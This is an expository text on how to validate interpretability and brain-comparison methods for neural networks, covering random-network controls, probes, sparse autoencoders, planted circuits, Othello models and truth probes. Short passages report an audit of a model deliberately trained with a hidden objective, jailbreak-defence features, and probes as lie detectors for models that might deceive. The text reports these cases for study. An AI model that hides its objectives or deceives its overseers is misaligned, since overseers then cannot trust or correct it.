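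It makes sense that the gain was clearer in the game. To predict people's choices, a model has to track things like which option has recently led to a reward, and the players' brains have to track them too. Training on choices could therefore increase the information Centaur shares with the brain, whether or not Centaur uses it as people do.

Several critics doubt that it does. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With everything deleted except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't understand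 the tasks.

Their evidence shows that Centaur can do well without knowing what the task is, but not that it ignores the instructions when it has them. It did significantly worse in all three altered versions. In the version with the false instruction to choose J, the text still included the participant's earlier choices, which plainly didn't follow that instruction. A human reader would also soon stop expecting J.

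Other tests are stronger evidence against the idea that Centaur works like a mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and that the same method could fit behaviour that isn't human.

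Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur is not yet a theory, but one of their examples shows how it can still help. They started with a simple model of how people use experts' ratings to choose between two products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model got wrong, and found that people sometimes preferred the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had liked it. After they revised the simple model to allow for this, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people could understand it. Centaur can be used this way whether or not it reaches its predictions as people do.

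### Shared information and shared computation

If a model's brain score remains high after the controls, its activations carry some of the same information as the brain's activity. That is a substantial finding, particularly when the information concerns meaning, but it doesn't show whether the model and the brain compute anything in the same way.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, apply this point to next-word prediction. A network that learns to predict words may discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. Its activations would then fit brain recordings even if the brain never predicted words. The cross-lingual study also casts doubt on prediction as the explanation. If prediction explained the fit, one might expect the layers that best fit the recordings to follow some measure of how surprising each word is, but they did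 not.

Comparing scores may not even identify the best of several candidates. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tests this with 20 vision models that researchers had fitted to 4.5 million human judgements about which picture was the odd one out. They had each model produce artificial judgements, then fitted all 20 models to each set. The model that had produced the judgements did not always fit them best. The researchers could detect this because they knew which model was the right answer, which nobody knows in advance with brain recordings.

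*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an experiment that goes beyond correlation. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting words. These models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that language models need to resemble the brain to be competent with language. A more modest explanation is that the training removed information about meaning and grammar, which a model needs both for those tasks and for predicting brain activity.

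Schrimpf and colleagues suggested recording brain responses to the sentences on which models disagree most. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so neither sentence length nor a sum of fixed word meanings could predict any difference between the brain's responses to them. A model that predicted the difference correctly would have to use word order.

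## Can interpretability methods tell a real mechanism from none?

Interpretability methods, which researchers use to find concepts and computations inside a network, can mislead in the same way as the untrained GPT-2 XL's brain score. A method that seems to find a mechanism in a trained network may be picking up something that a network without the mechanism also has.

An interpretability method, like a medical test, has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it gives a positive result when the mechanism is absent, and a detection rate, which is how often it gives one when the mechanism is present. Suppose half the networks in a collection compute sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, and a method gives a positive result for 90% of those networks and 60% of the others. A positive result then raises the probability that a network computes sentiment only from 50%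 to 60%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, a positive result would raise it to about 95%.

To measure false alarms, researchers need systems that they know lack the mechanism. To measure detection, they need systems whose mechanism they already know.

### A dead salmon and a random network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then compared activity in each of 8,064 voxels between the photograph and rest periods, and called a voxel active if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

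With that many tests, chance alone should produce about eight active voxels. Neighbouring voxels also have similar noise, partly because standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much more lenient threshold. Every major brain-imaging software package already included such corrections, but in the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

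*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity related to the reviews' sentiment. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found statistically significant correlations. A probe trained on the activations could also tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance, although the model had learned nothing about language.

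Researchers had already seen this problem with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others showed that these maps can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. A map that traces a bird's outline seems to explain well why a network answered "bird", but a program that only finds edges would draw much the same map.

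*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds. One is the estimand/claim mismatch, between what researchers measure and what they claim. The others are:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, because researchers ran many tests without correcting for them, or because a different sample or random starting point would have given a different answer.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, as when researchers look for a single direction for a concept that the network doesn't store as a direction.
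- Non-identifiability: the evidence leaves the explanation underdetermined, as when different parts of a network could each account for its answer.

The salmon result is an estimation error that a statistical correction can fix. The random BERT result also involves a mismatch between what the probe detects and what its success is taken to show. A correction should remove the weak correlations, but the probe will still succeed because the information it reads is present in the network. Even a random network gives the word "awful" the same starting numbers whenever it appears, and later layers pass on a scrambled version of them. A probe can learn that this scrambled pattern goes with bad reviews, so its success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

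### How much better than random?

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with an accuracy of 82%. Half the reviews are favourable, so guessing would give 50%, and the probe is 32 points above chance. But if the same kind of probe gets 74% on a copy of the network with random weights, it is only 8 points above what the network's design and the text provide without any learning. (These numbers are invented.)

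Even the 8 points could be luck, since one random network differs from another. Researchers can check this by making many random networks, training a probe on each, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks reaches 82%, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or about 14%, and the trained network's lead is no longer convincing.

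*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for a trained BERT and 100 random ones. Sentiment probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe can do well even on a random network just by recognising the word.

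Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The salmon paper repeated this test with a small model, Pythia-160m. It kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and randomised the layers that follow. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly more than chance. So the model had learned something about geography, but much of the location information that probes found was already in its embeddings.

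### Finding concepts that nobody chose

A probe looks for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody has thought to look for. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, d₁ to dₘ are the patterns in the dictionary, and z₁ to zₘ are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one word. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to x while using few patterns. The dictionary can be much longer than the list of activations. For a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B that produces 2,304 numbers per word, researchers have used a dictionary of 73,728 patterns. They hope each pattern is a feature that stands for one concept. Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature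 this way.

Nobody can study 73,728 features by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A language model then uses this description to predict where else the feature is active. The feature's interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

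*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained and random transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Among the larger networks, features from random ones scored about as well as features from trained ones. As a control, the researchers also ran trained networks with a new random embedding each time a word appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the method doesn't score everything highly.

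The features did differ. In the random networks, they tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A description like "the word *river*" can be accurate, and so get a high score, without showing that the network has learned anything about rivers.

The problem doesn't arise everywhere. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found one in single-layer models. Adam Karvonen and others found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. This may be because chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, correspond less neatly to single symbols in the input than many language concepts do.

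Later work has looked for measures that separate the two cases better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores on a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the researchers trained new autoencoders from different random starting points. Recurrence could therefore serve as a second check, though many features of trained networks would fail it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

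*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) proposes a measure of how abstract a feature is, which Heap and colleagues had called for. In 73% to 84% of pairs, the measure correctly ranked a feature that depends on context as more abstract than one that follows a particular word or fragment. The researchers also applied it to features used to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Most of the features that worked best turned out to track position in the text rather than harmful intent, so a feature's usefulness as a defence does not show that it detects harmful intent.

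### Does the autoencoder find what is there?

All these tests randomise the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also tests the autoencoders themselves. It first measures detection, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns. On average, 20 patterns were present at a time, and some were much more common than others. Although four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, three of them found only 7% to 9% of the patterns, almost all among the most common, and the best type found 43%.

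Nobody knows the right patterns in real activations, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random. The restricted versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones, which seems to count against the method. The average interpretability score was 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

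However, the closest matches come from versions that were only partly random. Each pattern started in a random direction but could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which left a lot of room to learn. When the team fixed the patterns completely, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on editing facts instead of 0.73. Those two measures can therefore distinguish learned patterns from fully random ones. A test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, such as a text's subject or programming language, was much less informative. In one comparison, fixed random patterns and learned ones both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of patterns, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

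*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applied this check to its own method. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to detect how supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) changed a model's activations. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones, they detected the change just as clearly. They concluded that the change was real but that detecting it was not evidence about the autoencoder's features.

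### A chip that engineers fully understand

A method can pass tests with random networks and still fail to find mechanisms that exist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods of neuroscience could find the mechanisms in the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it as it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

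None of the methods recovered the explanation that engineering students learn of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then fetches the next one. It carries out instructions using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which combines them.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for some games but not for others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so a researcher who concluded that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors would be wrong.

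Recording individual transistors was no more helpful. Some switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, just as some neurons respond to particular levels of light. Yet the five that Jonas and Kording present as examples have no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

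Other methods found real features of the chip. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types. The chip has only one physical type, but some of the groups corresponded to roles, such as storing information. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of calculations. For *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction, and for *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it, but knowing about both signals doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

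Jonas and Kording wanted the kind of understanding found in a textbook, and all of the methods failed by that standard. One would have succeeded if the question had been whether the chip has a clock. The experiment was also limited to starting up games, which involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. But brain researchers can rarely arrange that, and a chip with one kind of transistor and no random noise should be easier to study than a brain.

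### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can examine everything in a neural network, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip, but they usually don't have a correct explanation of how it works to check their answers against. One solution is to write a short program and convert it directly into a transformer's weights, using a tool such as Google DeepMind's Tracr. Researchers can then check their answers against the program. These weights are much tidier than those training produces, so a method that succeeds on them might fail on an ordinary network.

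*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps of a known program. Each network therefore has a known circuit, a set of parts and connections that together perform a task. In tests on these networks, a method called ACDC was much better at finding the true circuits than an older approach based on pruning. It was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method that estimates how much each connection matters.

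Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared more methods, mostly on ordinary language models. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the rest of the model receives activations from a different sentence. In the benchmark's notation,

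faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the alternative, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the same task. The table compares results on this network and GPT-2 Small. The figures for the known circuit are the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The figures for GPT-2 Small are the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 across circuits of different sizes, so 0 is perfect.

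| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching replaces the signal on one connection at a time and measures the effect on the output. It found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for these uneven results. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, although several may matter only in combination. Information flow routes, which compare what one part sends with what the next receives, without intervening, equalled one of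 the best methods on the planted circuit but found much less faithful circuits in GPT-2. A single planted circuit is not enough to rank the methods, but these results suggest that a faithful circuit may not be the true one.

The benchmark's other half tests whether methods can find a particular quantity inside a model. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If part of a model stores the carried digit, then replacing that part's activity with its activity during 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best method got the predicted answer in 65% of such tests at its best layer. Selecting ordinary activations got 58%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features got 55%. On Gemma 2 2B, no method exceeded 44%. These low scores could mean that the methods missed the carried digit or that the model adds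 numbers without carrying.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods improved the search for circuits, as did discarding parts whose effect on the model was unstable. Entrants also got substantially better at finding quantities such as the carried digit by reading the activations in more flexible, non-linear ways. These more flexible methods also need to be tested for false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sufficiently flexible methods of this general kind found the target mechanism even in random networks.

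In auditing exercises, researchers plant a behaviour in a model instead of a circuit. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data worked out the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, but the teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. The exercise also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it didn't test whether the teams would report one that wasn't there.

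### Are these tests fair?

One reply to the results on random networks is that the features found in them are real. Language has a lot of structure before any network processes it, because most words are rare and many concepts have their own words. Heap and colleagues show mathematically that multiplying data by random weights preserves this kind of structure, and their small experiments suggest that a random network can even make it more pronounced. An autoencoder that finds a feature for "river" in a random network may therefore be describing the network correctly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this some support, since it reports a small similarity between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomised copy.

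This reply is right about what the autoencoder found, but it supports only modest claims. The activations in both networks do carry information about which word appeared. But an equally high score for both networks is no evidence that a model has learned the concept of a river, because that claim isn't true of both.

Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than learned ones. Researchers can't be sure which mechanism an ordinarily trained network has learned for a task. If they force a particular mechanism on it, they know which one it uses, but the network may be unusually neat. Success on planted circuits is therefore weak evidence that an interpretability method will work on a large language model, and failure is more informative. For this reason, *InterpBench* treats its networks as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find their circuits won't give faithful results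 on the most advanced models. That is probably right, although forcing a circuit on a network could also make the network strange in ways that handicap a method designed for ordinary ones.

Random networks are also a limited test for false alarms because they can't do the task. Researchers usually study models that do it well, but those models may use a different mechanism from the one researchers report. The digital sphinx was such a case, since its virtual fly walked realistically with a worm's wiring for a brain. A harder test for a method that looks for carrying would use two networks that give the same answers to the same sums, one trained to carry and the other to look up the answers in a memorised table. The method should detect carrying only in the first.

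## When does a model use the information found inside it?

Suppose a network turns each film review into two numbers, one for how favourable the review is and one for its length, and calculates its answer from the first number alone. A probe could read the review's length perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not affect the answer.

A successful probe shows only that a piece of information is present in a language model's activations, because nobody knows beforehand which activations affect the output. Researchers need other evidence to show that the model uses that information.

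### Training a probe

A linear probe that sorts sentences into true and false gives each one a score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b

in which x₁ to xₖ are the activations in one layer, and w₁ to wₖ and b are adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model, until most of the true sentences have positive scores and most of the false ones have negative scores. Researchers usually report the percentage of new sentences that the probe classifies correctly.

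Activations can't contain more information about a subject than the text that produced them, but a probe can show that the network has put that information into a form that is easy to read. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can read more complicated forms, though it may also do some of the processing itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "river" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising what goes with it. They defined

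selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could memorise almost any set of labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the extra layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

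Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind are too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best system for the task only memorises. A highly selective probe is therefore not relying mainly on memorised words, but it could still be using another shortcut.

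In more recent work, researchers sometimes design the control to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would help it when copied into an attempt to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they had detected something besides position.

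Training a probe on random labels is a less informative control when every test question is new. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a probe that read the answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy. The same kind of probe got 28% when trained on random labels. But even a powerful probe can only guess the random label of a question it has never seen, so unless questions recur, this control can't show whether the probe computes the answers itself. A linear probe got only 32% on the real labels, so someone who had tried only a linear probe might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answers.

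### How high is a high score?

A probe's score also depends on how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what some simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. The difference between them is the headroom, and

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

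In one experiment, a network had to combine the results of several studies, and a probe estimated from its activations how precise the combined evidence was. When Garg switched to a different type of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the switch and 82% after it, so the network was doing as well as before with less informative data.

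Two explanations of what a model is tracking sometimes predict exactly the same probe score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes language models that read long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep track of how probable each hidden state is. Probes could read these probabilities from the models' activations, but a model might only be tracking which symbol is likely to come next. The two explanations predict different scores for most of the processes, but not for one called Mess3, where a linear formula converts the hidden-state probabilities into the next-symbol probabilities and back, so no linear probe could show which set the model is tracking.

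### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know whether a move is legal, a player has to know each disc's current colour, which may have changed many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of the squares played, such as E3 or D6, and was never given the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four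 possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares in the trained network, but on about 26% in the random one, so the extra layer couldn't reconstruct the board from just any trace of the moves.

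To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, because the edits changed its moves in the particular ways the altered boards required.

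Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a disc's colour depends on both that and whose turn it is. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's turn is −1, then

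colour = owner × turn

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can add these two numbers but can't multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for colours. Editing became easier too. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the resulting moves.

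The 75% score for colours is no better than someone could get by knowing only which squares had discs and guessing the colours. About 53% of squares were empty in the positions that Li and colleagues used, so that person would be right about 76% of the time. A researcher who tested only colours would therefore have had a respectable-looking score but no evidence that the network tracked captures.

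### Is there one board inside?

The edits show that the network uses information about the board, but not that it works out the whole board before deriving its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. In those cases, it can't have derived the moves from the finished board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. But editing the board still changed the network's moves in late positions, with only about 0.11 errors, so the network may use several methods at once.

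Later studies disagree about how much of a world model this is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. The models had also learned similar features, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and Othello models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal rather than the board itself.

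These findings are compatible. A network can contain accurate information about every square and still be organised mainly around predicting the next move, because it was trained to do that.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ran a harsher test on chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 models and played each against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 could be made to play an illegal move. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the model itself would have chosen, and in 97% when the opponent looked for the moves most likely to cause an error.

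Another opponent chose whichever move would make a board probe most inaccurate. If the models relied on what the probe read, this should have been an effective way to cause errors, but for all 12 models trained on random games, it was less effective than playing at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in choosing moves. However, their probes read only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished its prediction. The Othello edits worked best when they started around the middle of the network, so the chess models might have used a board in an earlier layer.

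### Do truth probes detect truth?

A probe that could tell whether a language model regards a sentence as true would be useful as a lie detector. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies, and reported high accuracy. Collin Burns and others developed a method that needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe that gives them probabilities p and q with a low value of

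(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident about one of them.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025). Azaria and Mitchell had used statements without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. With the second method, they found probes that met the mathematical condition almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time.

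A probe can score a perfect zero on the formula without tracking truth, for example by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns's method includes a step meant to remove this shortcut, but negating a sentence also switches many other properties, such as whether most people in the West believe it.

To train a probe with labels, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Such sentences are usually also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and get the same score.

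Truth probes have since improved, including on negated sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and others that used activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B to label statements true or false with 94% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a crude shortcut. But the test used only unambiguous truths and falsehoods, so the probe could still be detecting what people generally agree on rather than what is true.

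### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded by asking for more than accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this standard on the original statements but failed it when those statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect accuracy on every subject, since a model can have false beliefs. But if its "beliefs" were mostly wrong, they couldn't help explain why the model performs so well.

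A representation is coherent if it is consistent across logically related sentences and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. If a probe classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as believed by a model and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as disbelieved, it has not found a belief about where the cup is. Both of the older methods gave inconsistent results when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded negated sentences.

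Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that even within one subject, cities, the direction separating true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negated statements. A model could still track truth in this piecemeal way, but a probe trained on cities would then be of little help on a subject where researchers don't already know the answers, which is where they would most want to use it.

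A model uses a representation if the representation guides its output as a belief should. Suppose someone wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper option. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports a representation that fails this standard. Researchers could read a "belief" from a model's activations as it assessed a problem, but pushing the activations along that belief's direction did not change the model's final solutions.

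It is hard to test whether a model uses the information inside it, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other aims. A model that is trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it will answer differently from an honest one.

### The 2026 test

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the output of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between places in a text.

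The large models did well on accuracy, as their activations clearly separated true sentences from false ones. They also met the standard of use, since pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on theories that define a belief by the role it plays.

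This is much better evidence than a high score on one set of facts. The result on use is the hardest to interpret, because behaviour can change reliably but not in the way a new belief would change it. The record-player test is demanding because it predicts a particular wrong answer for a particular reason. The result on uniformity depends on the training data, so it shows that a common direction exists, but not that a probe trained on one subject would find it.

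A direction that tracked general agreement could also do well on all four standards. It would be accurate about settled facts, reasonably consistent when someone rewords a sentence, and similar across subjects, and a model trained on human writing might well use it. Researchers could distinguish it from a direction that tracks truth by testing common misconceptions, such as the idea that the colour red makes bulls angry. They would need to choose misconceptions that the model can correct when asked, since otherwise the probe might be detecting the model's own error rather than general agreement.

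## What do interventions on a model's internals establish?

When researchers edited the Othello network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match. A probe could not have provided this evidence, because it only reads activations. But an intervention directly shows only that changing part of a network in a certain way changes the network's output. It is harder to establish the more general conclusions researchers usually want, such as that the part normally does a particular job.

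### Ablation, patching and steering

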